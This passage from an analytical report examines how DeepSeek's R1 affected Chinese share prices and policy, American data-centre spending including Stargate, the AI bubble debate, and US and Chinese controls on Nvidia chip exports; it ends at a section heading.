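Hong Kong investors, like American ones, hardly reacted in the first week. Most of the rise came after the holiday, once the American sell-off had made DeepSeek famous. More than half of the rise came before anyone outside official circles knew of Xi's meeting.

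### Xi Jinping meets the entrepreneurs

On 17 February Xi held a symposium in Beijing for the heads of leading private companies, his first since November 2018. Liang attended, as did Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, and the heads of Tencent, Huawei and the carmaker BYD. The most surprising guest was Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, who had largely withdrawn from public life after the 2020 crackdown on his company Ant Group. Xi told the guests it was the right time for private companies to show what they could do.

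Investors took the meeting as a promise of official support. Gordon (2025), in *China tech firms like Alibaba and Lenovo are rallying on DeepSeek hype*, names it alongside DeepSeek as a reason for the rally. The Hang Seng Index rose by 3.7% on the day Reuters reported that the meeting was planned, about a fifth of the total gain to 5 March. Prices were also affected by news from the day before, when Alibaba's chairman confirmed that Apple would use Alibaba's AI in iPhones sold in China. A clearer sign that politics mattered was the fall of about 7% in Baidu's shares on the day of the meeting, after television pictures did not show its founder, Robin Li, among the guests.

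DeepSeek's success probably influenced the guest list more than the decision to hold the meeting. The government had already published a draft law to protect private business in October 2024, three months before R1, when growth was weak and private investment had stalled. Officials had also noticed Liang before most of the world did. On 20 January, the day of R1's release, he attended a separate meeting where Premier Li Qiang asked experts and business leaders for their views on the government's plans for the year.

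Singer and Sheehan's theory is that the party tightens control when it feels technologically strong. At the time of the meeting, confidence was high but the economy was weak, and Xi chose to reassure entrepreneurs, so economic weakness seems to have mattered more in this case. But he had also reassured them in November 2018, and the crackdown began two years later.

### What else could have raised share prices

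Chinese shares had risen sharply before DeepSeek released R1. On 24 September 2024 the central bank cut interest rates and offered hundreds of billions of yuan in loans for buying shares. The CSI 300, an index of large mainland companies, rose by about a third in two weeks, though it later lost part of that gain. Deutsche Bank, though enthusiastic about DeepSeek, dated the start of the bull market to 2024.

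Chinese shares were also cheap. Even on 5 March, companies in the Shanghai Composite Index were trading at about 14 times their annual earnings, which KrASIA describes as close to historical lows. Low prices can explain why shares had room to rise but not why they rose in February. American shares fell that month, with the Nasdaq down 4%, so some investors may simply have been looking for somewhere else to put their money.

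The best evidence that DeepSeek influenced the market is which shares rose. In February the Hang Seng Tech Index gained 17.9%, while the Shanghai Composite, which contains many more banks and industrial companies, gained 2.2%. Earlier stimulus or low valuations should have helped both indexes. On 5 February, the first day of trading in Shanghai after the holiday, an index of 50 companies on the city's technology exchange rose by 2.9%. Zhou (2025) reports in *Domestic AI savvy pushes markets up* that DeepSeek's partners and companies that had benefited from AI led the rise.

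The order of events therefore fits the view that DeepSeek changed investors' opinion of Chinese technology companies. It can't show how many investors shared the public's patriotic mood, and many probably bought Alibaba only because they expected others to buy it.

On 7 April, after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs and China retaliated, the Hang Seng Index fell by 13%, its largest one-day loss since 1997. The fall erased nearly all its gains since R1's release. Central Huijin, a state investment company, then bought shares in mainland funds to steady prices. According to The Star's *New tech leaves other sectors behind* (2026), a Bloomberg report, enthusiasm for Chinese technology was the main driver of the rally that followed. However, prices were low and the state was buying when the rally began.

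### Companies and officials adopt DeepSeek

Hundreds of Chinese companies added DeepSeek's models to their products within weeks. The computer maker Lenovo put one in its AI assistant. Baidu, which had its own models, made its chatbot free and promised to publish its next models. Robin Li told analysts that Baidu had learned from DeepSeek how much openness helps adoption. The link between DeepSeek and Baidu's decisions is among the best documented of the period, but Li was describing a response to a competitor. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, also gave a commercial reason for publishing models, saying that developers who use them tend to rent computing from Alibaba.

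Local officials were just as eager. Gordon reports that the Communist Party chief of Zhengzhou, a city in central China, told officials to study models such as DeepSeek's and use AI in making decisions. The Futian district of Shenzhen introduced 70 "digital employees" based on DeepSeek to handle documents and residents' requests. Because the model was free and popular with national leaders, officials took little risk by adopting it, so these announcements are better evidence of DeepSeek's political standing than of its usefulness to governments.

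### Six Little Dragons and many imitators

DeepSeek, Unitree and Feng's company, Game Science, all come from Hangzhou, a city of about 12 million people south-west of Shanghai. The press grouped them with Deep Robotics, the brain-interface company BrainCo and the design-software company Manycore as the city's "Six Little Dragons". In February 2025 state media in neighbouring Jiangsu province asked why its capital, Nanjing, had produced nothing similar. Shenzhen announced a 10-billion-yuan fund for AI and robotics.

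Some cities bought stakes in existing companies. In March 2025 Zhipu, a Beijing developer, raised more than 1 billion yuan from investors that included Hangzhou state funds, then 500 million from a state company in Zhuhai and 300 million from Chengdu. Cities that make such deals usually expect the company to open offices or a research centre there.

Hangzhou's record was hard to copy with money alone. DeepSeek had grown without state investment. Not all of the six companies were good investments, either. Manycore's shares soared at first after it listed in Hong Kong in April 2026. By October they had fallen more than 90% from their peak and were trading below the offer price, as Securities Times reported in *上市涨幅归“0”，MINIMAX，自高点大跌88%* (2026). Manycore's revenue had grown by only 1.5% in the first half of the year.

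### State funds and bank loans

National institutions promised far larger sums, but the timing suggests that DeepSeek did not prompt all of them. The state's 60-billion-yuan AI investment fund was legally established on 17 January 2025, three days before R1's release. On 23 January, Bank of China pledged at least 1 trillion yuan (about $138 billion) in loans and other finance for the AI industry over five years. Few people outside the industry had heard of R1 by then, and a state bank is unlikely to have prepared such a plan in the three days since its release.

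A national venture capital fund is a more plausible case. On 6 March the head of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, announced that the fund would aim to attract almost 1 trillion yuan from local governments and private investors. It would last 20 years, much longer than most, and invest in young companies working on technologies such as AI and quantum computing. The government launched it in December 2025 with 100 billion yuan from the central budget. DeepSeek's success may have helped the fund's supporters, but the cabinet had already told government funds on 7 January to take more risks and tolerate losses on individual investments.

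Private investors took longer to return to start-ups than to listed shares, but by the end of 2025 start-ups were raising money more easily. Wu Chenglin told the news agency AFP that his company, DeepWisdom, had almost collapsed three times before raising 220 million yuan in the year after R1. Shi Yaqiong of the investment firm Jinqiu Capital said young AI companies that might have started at a valuation of $10–20 million in 2024 expected twice that in 2025. Both appear in The Star's *Inside China's buzzing AI scene year after DeepSeek shock* (2026) and credit DeepSeek with the change in confidence, but their businesses benefit from the excitement, and AI investment was booming worldwide.

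### Four listings and what became of them

Four companies offered the public a more direct way to invest in Chinese AI. Moore Threads and MetaX, which design graphics chips to replace Nvidia's, listed in Shanghai in December 2025. The model developers Zhipu and MiniMax followed in Hong Kong in January 2026. MetaX rose by 693% on its first day, from an offer price of 104.66 yuan to 829.90. The other three also rose, then fell heavily from their peaks.

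| Company | First day of trading | Offer price | First close | Peak | Later close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore Threads | 5 December 2025 | 114.28 yuan | 600.50 yuan | 941.08 yuan | 415.48 yuan (7 September 2026) |
| Zhipu | 8 January 2026 | HK$116.20 | HK$131.50 | HK$2,980 | HK$319 (24 November 2026) |
| MiniMax | 9 January 2026 | HK$165 | HK$345 | HK$1,330 | HK$160.70 (22 October 2026) |

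R1 can't have prompted the two chipmakers to list, because both had started the process before its release. Companies must register for a period of supervised preparation before listing in mainland China, and Moore Threads did so in November 2024 and MetaX in mid-January 2025. Zhipu registered for a mainland listing in April 2025, so DeepSeek may have influenced its decision. Regulators also helped by making it easier in June 2025 for unprofitable technology companies to list in Shanghai.

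National confidence could still have raised the prices, but so could a shortage of shares, because early investors and some buyers in the offering had agreed not to sell for a set period. Only about 6% of Moore Threads' shares could trade when it listed. When another 5.5% became available on 7 September 2026, the price fell by 20%, the most the exchange allows in a day. Investors who had paid the offer price still had a paper profit of 264%, according to Yicai Global's *Moore Threads Falls by Limit After Chinese GPU Maker's First Share Unlock* (2026). Anyone who had bought at the first day's close had lost 31%.

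The next release of Moore Threads shares is much larger. According to Caixin's *摩尔线程近四成股本迎解禁 多家国资股东表态继续持有* (2026), almost 40% of the company's shares become tradable on 7 December 2026, raising the tradable portion from 12% to 51%. Several state shareholders have said they will keep theirs, and the company plans to buy back up to 1 billion yuan of shares. Its business has done better than its shares, with revenue up 147% in the first half of 2026 and a loss of just 11.6 million yuan. Moore Threads and MetaX both want to raise more money in Hong Kong. Chen (2026), in *China's Nvidia challenger MetaX eyes Hong Kong share sale*, reports that MetaX would spend the proceeds on its next chips, its supply chain and expansion abroad.

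MiniMax's shares fared worse when their trading restrictions ended on 9 July 2026, making 46% of them tradable at once. The price fell by almost 40% in three trading days, even though more than 80% of the investors concerned, including some with state owners, had said they would keep their shares. On the second of those days, the company announced that it would raise HK$16 billion by selling new shares and bonds. Securities Times's *MiniMax三天重挫近40%，跌破上市开盘价！原因是* (2026) adds that mainland investors could not yet buy MiniMax through the trading link with Hong Kong, so there were fewer potential buyers.

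Zhipu's case shows that these releases were only part of the problem. Less than 6% of its shares became tradable in July, yet by 20 July it had lost about 70% of its peak value. Analysts interviewed by Ke (2026), in *智谱股价跌破1000港元关口*, said the small number of shares in circulation had inflated the price. They also pointed to a worldwide fall in technology shares and to new models from competitors, including Moonshot's Kimi K3. In January investors had paid extra for Zhipu's shares because they had few other ways to buy shares in a Chinese model developer.

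Competition among Chinese developers had helped to create the national excitement, but it also made it hard for any of them to make money. MiniMax halved the price of its main model in June, and the American companies cut their prices too. Zhang (2026) reports in *GLM-5.4 之后，智谱离赚钱近了吗？* that Zhipu's revenue in the first half of 2026 was five times that of a year earlier, while its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, fell from 50% to 26.4%. Its adjusted loss grew to 1.96 billion yuan. Zhipu's shares rose 32% on the next trading day after it released a model in June, but fell 6% after another release in November.

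At HK$319, Zhipu's shares were still worth 2.7 times their offer price. MiniMax's shares had fallen slightly below their offer price by 22 October, according to East Money's *MiniMax破发！大模型价格战白热化 双雄回撤均超八成* (2026). But they rose by 19% on 3 December and another 17% on 4 December, after the company released M4, an open-weight model that runs on Chinese chips. Hong Kong technology shares overall fell on 4 December, according to National Business Daily's *香港恒生指数收跌1.17%，恒生科技指数跌1.38%，MiniMax涨超17%* (2026).

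### Official warnings and a weak economy

China's leaders began to worry about waste well before these shares fell. In July 2025 Xi complained that provinces kept proposing the same kinds of projects in AI, computing power and electric vehicles, and asked whether every province needed to develop these industries. In August, while promoting its AI Plus plan for spreading the technology through the economy, the National Development and Reform Commission warned local governments against following the crowd. In November it voiced fears that near-identical humanoid robots would flood the market and crowd out research. More than 150 Chinese companies were making them, and over half of these companies were start-ups or newcomers from other industries.

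Officials had seen this happen with data centres, which local governments and companies rushed to build after ChatGPT appeared. By mid-2025, many were using only 20–30% of their capacity. The rush began well before DeepSeek became famous, so national pride in R1 can't have caused it. Chinese local officials have long competed to build whatever industry Beijing favours, because growth and visible projects help their careers.

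Regulators also tried to cool the stock market. In January 2026 they raised the minimum deposit for buying shares with borrowed money from 80% of the loan to 100%. The Star reported that the chipmaker Cambricon was then trading at about 120 times expected earnings. A group of robotics shares was at more than 40 times, compared with 25 for the Nasdaq 100. The investment bank Jefferies was less worried, pointing out that China's AI companies were together worth only 6.5% as much as America's.

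Investors and officials had few alternatives to AI elsewhere in the economy. Investment in buildings, machinery and infrastructure fell by 3.8% in 2025, the first annual fall in decades, and property investment fell by about 17%. Consumers were spending cautiously, and local governments had lost much of their income from selling land to developers. People might have put money into AI because they believed in China's technological future, but AI was also one of the few industries still growing quickly.

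## Stargate and American spending on data centres

American companies were already spending far more on AI than Chinese ones when R1 appeared. On 21 January 2025, a day after R1's release, President Trump announced the largest American plan so far at the White House, alongside Sam Altman of OpenAI, Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment company SoftBank and Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) said that a new company, Stargate, intended to spend $500 billion over four years on American data centres for OpenAI's use, and would begin deploying $100 billion "immediately". The founding investors were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, a state-backed fund in Abu Dhabi. SoftBank was responsible for the finances and OpenAI for operations.

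The investors had committed much less than $100 billion. OpenAI and SoftBank would each put in $19 billion, and Oracle and MGX about $7 billion between them, according to Data Center Dynamics, which cited The Information. The project still had to raise $55 billion of the first $100 billion and all of the other $400 billion. Axios' *How is Stargate's $500B getting funded?* (2025) reported that SoftBank would borrow some of the money from outside lenders. The federal government promised no money. Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company, wrote that SoftBank had "well under $10B secured", which Altman denied.

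### What the partners had built by late 2026

Work on the first site, in Abilene, Texas, began long before the announcement. Builders started clearing land in mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, and the first of eight buildings was running by late September 2025. Oracle, which owns the chips, said in September 2026 that it had delivered six buildings with 618 megawatts of computing equipment. Epoch AI estimates that all eight were running by November, with 824 megawatts and the equivalent of about a million Nvidia H100 chips. Among the sites Epoch AI tracks, only xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has more computing power.

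Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) listed seven American sites in April 2026. The power figures below include cooling and lighting, so they are higher than those for computing equipment alone.

| Site | Planned power | Expected completion | Latest known progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | Late 2026 | Probably complete (November 2026) |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | Late 2028 | Construction well advanced (October 2026) |
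| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | Late 2028 | Under construction (September 2026) |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | Late 2028 | Under construction, nothing running (July 2026) |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Late 2028 | Foundations (April 2026) |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Late 2028 | Foundations (April 2026) |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | Unknown | Some land cleared (April 2026) |

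Epoch AI estimates the cost of Abilene at $31.2 billion, about 6% of the headline sum, after nearly half of the four years. The partners have spent more than that in total, because they have also spent money on the unfinished sites. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* gives a projected cost of $53 billion for 1,400 megawatts of computing equipment, and its *OpenAI Stargate Milam* gives $32.5 billion for 857 megawatts. All three estimates work out at about $38 million per megawatt, so Epoch AI seems to have used a standard price.

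The plans have changed repeatedly. In September 2025 SoftBank (2025) announced five more sites with its partners and said the project was ahead of schedule. Five months later, The Financial News' *U.S. AI Data Center Project 'Stargate' Still Not Up and Running* (2026) relayed a report that disagreements among the partners had stalled the joint project for more than a year. These accounts can both be true, because OpenAI had gone ahead through separate deals. Oracle buys the chips for most sites, and SoftBank buys them for the others. "Stargate" came to refer more to OpenAI's data centres than to a single company with $500 billion.

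OpenAI also dropped a plan to enlarge Abilene. OpenAI executive Sachin Katti said the company preferred to put the capacity elsewhere, according to TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center*. Microsoft took over the adjacent site. At Shackelford, the power supply is only now catching up with construction. Thomas (2026) reports in the Cleanview newsletter that the developer's first permit covered less than half of the electricity the campus needs, and that Texas approved a larger plant with 620 gas engines in November 2026.

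Financing was as hard to arrange as power. Data Center Frontier's *SoftBank, DigitalBridge, and Stargate* describes uncertainty over the Michigan site in late 2025, after talks with an important backer reportedly stalled. By 2026 OpenAI's suppliers were carrying much of the risk. In February OpenAI raised $110 billion, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank. In August it leased another enormous campus in Ohio from a SoftBank subsidiary, SB Energy, with the first 800 megawatts due in 2028. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Nvidia agreed to cover up to $105 billion of SB Energy's losses if OpenAI left and nobody else wanted the site. The guarantee suggests that lenders did not trust OpenAI to pay for 20 years.

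### Where China comes into the argument

OpenAI promised in its announcement that Stargate would "secure American leadership in AI" and protect national security. The announcement didn't name China, but Trump called China a competitor at the launch, and Reuters' *OpenAI, SoftBank each commit $19 billion to Stargate AI data center* described the project as a way to help the United States stay ahead of China.

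OpenAI was more direct when it addressed the government. In an "economic blueprint" published a week before R1's release, it wrote that $175 billion in global funds was waiting to be invested in AI projects and would go to Chinese-backed ones if the United States failed to attract it. In March 2025, in a submission on the White House's planned AI strategy, it cited DeepSeek as evidence that America's lead "is not wide and is narrowing". In a letter that October, it warned officials of an "electron gap", noting that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States 51. OpenAI also used the letter to ask the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres and servers.

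In May 2025 Altman testified at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on "winning the AI race" that the American lead over China was not large. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the senators that the winner would be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted. His argument supports building data centres abroad as well as at home.

Companies mentioned China less often to their shareholders. On an earnings call in January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg defended Meta's choice to publish its models, saying that there would be a global standard for open AI models and that, for national advantage, it should be American. He also said it was too early to tell how DeepSeek would affect spending on infrastructure.

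Much of the difference comes from the audience. A government can grant permits, tax credits and power connections, so a company has reason to describe its data centre to officials as a national asset. Shareholders want to know when they will get their money back. The argument about competition with China may have made data centres cheaper or politically easier to build without being the reason companies wanted to build them.

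### Budgets, rivals and the timing

The largest American companies decided to spend heavily before they could have reacted to R1. On 3 January 2025 Microsoft said it would invest $80 billion in AI data centres in its financial year to June, more than half of it in the United States. When an interviewer at Davos asked Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, about Musk's doubts over Stargate's money, Nadella said only that he was good for his $80 billion (Fortune, 2025). Meta announced a 2025 budget of $60–65 billion on 24 January, four days after R1's release but before the market fall. Budgets of this size depend on land, power and chip orders arranged many months ahead.

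After the fall, companies raised their spending plans. In February Alphabet, Google's parent, announced plans to spend $75 billion in 2025. It raised this to $85 billion in July and at least $91 billion in October. It attributed the July increase to demand from cloud customers, who rent its computers. Meta raised its plan to $70–72 billion, and Amazon raised its plan from about $100 billion to about $125 billion.

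American companies' fear of one another also explains the spending better than their fear of China. In July 2024, six months before DeepSeek released R1, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that the risk of investing too little was "dramatically greater" than the risk of investing too much. Unneeded data centres could still be used for other work, but a company that fell behind might not recover. Zuckerberg similarly said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate, but that being late to superintelligence would be worse. If every company reasons this way, they will all build, even if they would be better off all building less.

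Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, collected similar explanations that executives gave with their results in October 2026. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called AI "a once in a lifetime opportunity" and predicted that its cloud business would grow by over 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Meta promised that its AI would become profitable as running costs fell. Fitzgerald also counted mentions of superintelligence and found none by Amazon or Google. The Ideas Letter's *The People's Republic of Techno-Optimists* offers another explanation, that a quest to reach AGI before China has driven the investment. Some executives may believe this, but Amazon and Google did not give it to their investors as a reason for the spending.

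American companies would therefore probably have spent about as much in 2025 without a Chinese competitor. The evidence is weaker for OpenAI, which is private, had little revenue compared with its plans and depended more on outside support. Appealing to patriotism may have helped it find partners and sites that an ordinary start-up could not have found.

### Why cheaper AI can require more chips

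Nadella responded to the market fall by citing the Jevons paradox, an idea from the English economist William Stanley Jevons. In *The Coal Question* (1865), Jevons observed that better steam engines did more work with each ton of coal, yet Britain burned more coal than before. Cheaper power had made it worthwhile to use engines in many more places.

Whether this happens depends on how strongly use responds to price. Economists call this the price elasticity of demand, written ε. If use is proportional to *p*^(−ε), where *p* is the cost of one answer, and the cost falls only because each answer takes less computation, then

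total computation ∝ *p* × *p*^(−ε) = *p*^(1−ε)

If the computation for each answer falls to a tenth and the elasticity is 0.7, people ask for about 5 times as many answers, and total computation halves. If the elasticity is 1.3, they ask for about 20 times as many, and total computation doubles. The paradox requires an elasticity above 1, and nobody knew the elasticity for AI in January 2025.

Jassy told investors in February 2025 that customers had spent more on computing when Amazon's cloud services made it cheaper. The later growth in AI use fits this argument but doesn't prove it, because models also became more capable, reasoning models wrote far longer answers, and companies started using AI agents that work for hours. Each of these changes raises demand at any given price, so total use could have grown quickly even if the price elasticity of demand was below 1. R1 made an answer cheaper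 to compute, but it also encouraged developers to build models that compute much more before answering.

The argument also applies mainly to running models. When training becomes more efficient, a developer can train the same model on fewer chips, or a better one on the same number. Because of competition, nearly all developers choose the better model. Meta, for example, expects to make its AI more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year and still increase its spending on data centres.

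### Spending in the two countries

Capital expenditure is what a company spends on lasting assets. The 2025 figures below are rounded from the companies' accounts, and the plans come from Fitzgerald.

| Company | Spent in 2025 | Plan for 2026, in January | Plan for 2026, in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $131 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $91 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
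| Meta | $72 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | $118 billion | Over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | About $410 billion | Over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Microsoft's total is higher than the $80 billion that Chan cited to Congress because Chan's figure was a budget for the financial year to June 2025. Other totals differ because analysts count different things. EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026) cites the data firm FactSet's estimate of nearly $800 billion for 2026, which includes finance leases and customers' prepayments. Not all of this money is for AI. Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in spending in the third quarter of 2026, and much of the rest went on things like warehouses.

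Chinese companies spend much less. In February 2025 Alibaba planned to spend 380 billion yuan over three years, more than it had spent on cloud and AI in the previous ten. By November it reported spending about 120 billion yuan in four quarters. Tencent spent 77 billion yuan in 2024 and planned to spend more in 2025, but lowered its forecast in November 2025 because it could not get enough chips. ByteDance doesn't publish accounts, but the Financial Times reported in December 2025 that the company had spent about 150 billion yuan that year and planned to spend 160 billion in 2026.

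Together the three spent roughly 350 billion yuan in 2025, or just under $50 billion. The four American companies spent about eight times as much. The comparison is approximate because the periods don't match exactly. It also omits China's state-owned telecoms operators, which build many of the country's data centres, and Oracle and xAI on the American side. Tencent's experience shows that factors other than willingness to spend also limited investment.

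Stanford University's annual AI Index shows an even wider gap in private investment, with $285.9 billion in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. These figures measure money that investors put into AI companies, such as SoftBank's stake in OpenAI. They exclude data centres that Amazon and Alibaba fund from their own profits, so they cannot simply be added to capital expenditure.

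The Stanford figures also leave out much of China's public money. Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites the same index's estimate that Chinese government funds invested $184 billion in AI between 2000 and 2023. Spread evenly, that is about $8 billion a year, which would reduce the ratio of American to Chinese investment to roughly 14 to 1. If the funds had invested it all in the last ten of those years, the ratio would be about 9 to 1. Subsidised electricity, free land and cheap loans from state banks would reduce it further, but nobody has a reliable total for these. The Stanford figure is therefore misleading as a measure of national effort, though state money probably falls far short of closing the gap.

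### How much of America's growth came from AI

By late 2025 the spending was large enough to affect the whole American economy. The Ideas Letter repeats an estimate that AI investment produced as much as 92% of economic growth in the first half of the year. The figure comes from the Harvard economist Jason Furman, who measured investment in information-processing equipment and software. That category makes up about 4% of the economy and includes ordinary laptops and office programs as well as AI servers.

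The main dispute is about imports. Gross domestic product (GDP) measures what a country produces, so statisticians add investment and subtract imports. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre and $60 million of that buys servers from Taiwan and Mexico, investment rises by $100 million but GDP rises by only $40 million. Furman didn't subtract imports to get his 92%. The research firm MRB Partners did, and concluded that AI accounted for 20–25% of growth in 2025. Jan Hatzius, chief economist at Goldman Sachs, put the contribution of AI investment for the year at "basically zero". The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimated 39% of growth for the first nine months, before subtracting imports.

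The period Furman measured also makes AI's share of growth look larger. Companies rushed to import goods before Trump's tariffs took effect, which depressed measured growth early in 2025, and any contribution looks large as a share of a small total. Furman cautioned that the economy would still have grown without AI, because interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and other businesses would have invested more.

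A figure between zero and a quarter is therefore more credible than 92% for the direct contribution of AI investment to growth. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser and a former venture capitalist, still used a high estimate to make a political case in November 2025, when he cited a report that AI accounted for half of growth and warned that a reversal would risk recession. Supporters had justified the investment as a way to beat China, and Sacks was now presenting it as necessary to the economy.

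### The argument over a bubble

A bubble forms when people pay more for assets than future earnings can justify, usually because they expect prices to keep rising. Altman said in August 2025 that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI, though he also thought the technology was enormously important. Investors can be overexcited about an important technology, as they were about railways in the 1840s and the internet in the 1990s.

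By October 2026 the spending had used up most of the cash that once made it look safe. Free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital expenditure, came to $62 billion for the four largest companies over the previous year, down 70% from $209 billion. In the third quarter it was negative for Amazon, Google and Meta. Google had also committed to $924 billion in future purchases. About 65% of its spending on computing infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years. If it spends $200 billion in 2026 in the same proportions, that equipment alone will add about $22 billion a year to its costs for six years. Critics such as the investor Michael Burry argue that AI chips become obsolete sooner, which would mean that current profits are overstated.

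Sceptics also point to circular deals. Amazon and Nvidia invested in OpenAI and, in the same week, announced agreements to supply it with computing. Some of the demand for new data centres thus comes from customers funded by their suppliers. If investors lost confidence in OpenAI, Oracle would lose its main tenant at Abilene and Nvidia could owe SB Energy billions.

The data centres are in use, however. Much of the fibre-optic cable that telecoms companies laid in the late 1990s carried no traffic for years, whereas AI developers in 2026 could not get enough capacity. In September, Uko (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* that both companies were looking for sites of 20–30 megawatts because their largest projects would not be ready in time. Microsoft lowered its 2026 budget by $5 billion only because suppliers were late. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech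 earnings are a crucial report card*, found strong demand and "monstrous" spending in the October results. Investors' fear that efficient models would leave chips idle, which drove down Nvidia's shares in January 2025, has so far proved wrong.

Even when data centres are full, customers may not be paying enough to cover their costs. Meta admits that its AI is expensive to run and not yet profitable, and a price that covers electricity may not cover the chips. The four companies can survive a mistake because their older businesses earn large profits. OpenAI, Oracle and the lenders behind individual sites have less room for error because they have to make payments for many years on equipment that may need replacing in six years.

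## Nvidia's chips for China, and export controls on both sides

American developers struggled to get enough AI chips because of high demand. Chinese developers also needed government permission to buy the best ones. The US government decided which Nvidia chips could be sold to China, and from mid-2025 the Chinese government increasingly decided whether companies there could buy them.

Nvidia designed its H20 chip in 2023 to stay within that October's export limits. The H20 scores 2,368 (148 × 16) on the US government's measure of arithmetic performance, just below the 2,400 at which Nvidia would have had to notify officials before selling a chip of its density. The H200, released in 2024, is far more powerful. In 2025 the US government restricted the H20, allowed it again, and then decided to allow the H200 too.

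### Why memory matters for reasoning models

Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip can read data from its memory. The H20 has 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed but 83% of its bandwidth. The table also includes two newer Nvidia chips and Huawei's Ascend 910C, the main Chinese alternative in 2025.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Position in China, December 2026 |
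|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 trillion | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | Needs a US licence |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 trillion | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | US grants licences, but Nvidia expects no sales |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | About 2,250 trillion | Up to 192 GB | 8 TB/s | US bans sales |
| Nvidia Rubin | About 4,000 trillion | 288 GB | Up to 22 TB/s | US bans sales |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | About 780 trillion | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | Chinese product |

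To write one token, a chip has to read every parameter the model uses for that token and do about two operations with each. The 37 billion that DeepSeek's R1 uses take up 37 gigabytes as 8-bit numbers. Both Nvidia chips do 8-bit arithmetic at twice the speed in the table, so the times for one token are:

- H20: 37 GB ÷ 4,000 GB/s = 9.3 milliseconds to read, and 74 billion ÷ 296 trillion = 0.25 milliseconds to calculate
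- H200: 37 GB ÷ 4,800 GB/s = 7.7 milliseconds to read, and 74 billion ÷ 1,979 trillion = 0.04 milliseconds to calculate

The full R1 model is too large for one chip, but splitting it across several shortens both times by about the same factor. For a single user, the H200 is therefore only about 1.2 times as fast as the H20, even though it calculates almost seven times as fast.

A chip that serves many users at once can read the parameters once and use them for everyone's next token. By the same figures, the H20 reaches the limit of its arithmetic at about 37 users and the H200 at about 206, so the H200 is much better for a busy service. Its real advantage is smaller, because different users' tokens go to different experts and the chip must read each user's earlier tokens separately. Reasoning models' long answers add to this reading, which makes memory more important. The H20 looked like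 a poor chip in 2023 but became much more useful once developers turned to reasoning models.

Training processes many tokens together, so it depends more on arithmetic speed. V3's main training run took 54 days on H800s, which calculate as fast as the H200. It would have taken about a year on the same number of H20s at the same efficiency.

### The H20 in 2025

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip in China. The requirement covered chips with the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed, and officials cited the risk that buyers would use them in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for chips and parts it could no longer sell.

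Nvidia announced on 14 July that the government had promised to grant licences after all. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, had met President Trump a few days earlier. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the decision to CNBC the next day. He said the H20 was part of a trade agreement under which China would supply rare-earth magnets, and that it was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. He also described a strategy of selling Chinese developers enough chips to get them "addicted to the American technology stack".

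In August, Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from licensed chips sold in China. He had asked for 20%. Lawyers doubted that the deal was legal, because the US constitution forbids taxes on exports and a 2018 law forbids charging for export licences. The deal also weakened the case officials had made in April, because a payment to the Treasury does not stop a chip from ending up in a supercomputer.

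By then Chinese officials were discouraging purchases. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over allegations that the H20 contained tracking and remote shutdown functions, which Nvidia denied. Chinese officials had some reason to ask, because American lawmakers had recently proposed location checks for exported chips. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told companies, including ByteDance and Alibaba, to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter to October.

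### How "addicted" sounded in China

The Ideas Letter connects Lutnick's remark with the Opium Wars. In 1839, Chinese officials destroyed foreign merchants' opium at Humen, in southern China, and Britain responded with the war that began the century of humiliation. When a US cabinet secretary spoke of getting Chinese people addicted to a foreign product, he evoked, apparently without meaning to, one of the most painful episodes in the country's history.

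The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that senior Chinese officials found Lutnick's remark insulting and that regulators acted against the H20 partly because of it. If so, this is one of the clearest cases of national feeling affecting a decision about AI. But the report relied on unnamed sources, and Bloomberg had reported in September 2024 that officials were urging companies to buy Chinese chips instead of the H20. The remark may have made officials act sooner or more harshly, but they were already trying to replace Nvidia's chips.

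### The H200: licences without many deliveries

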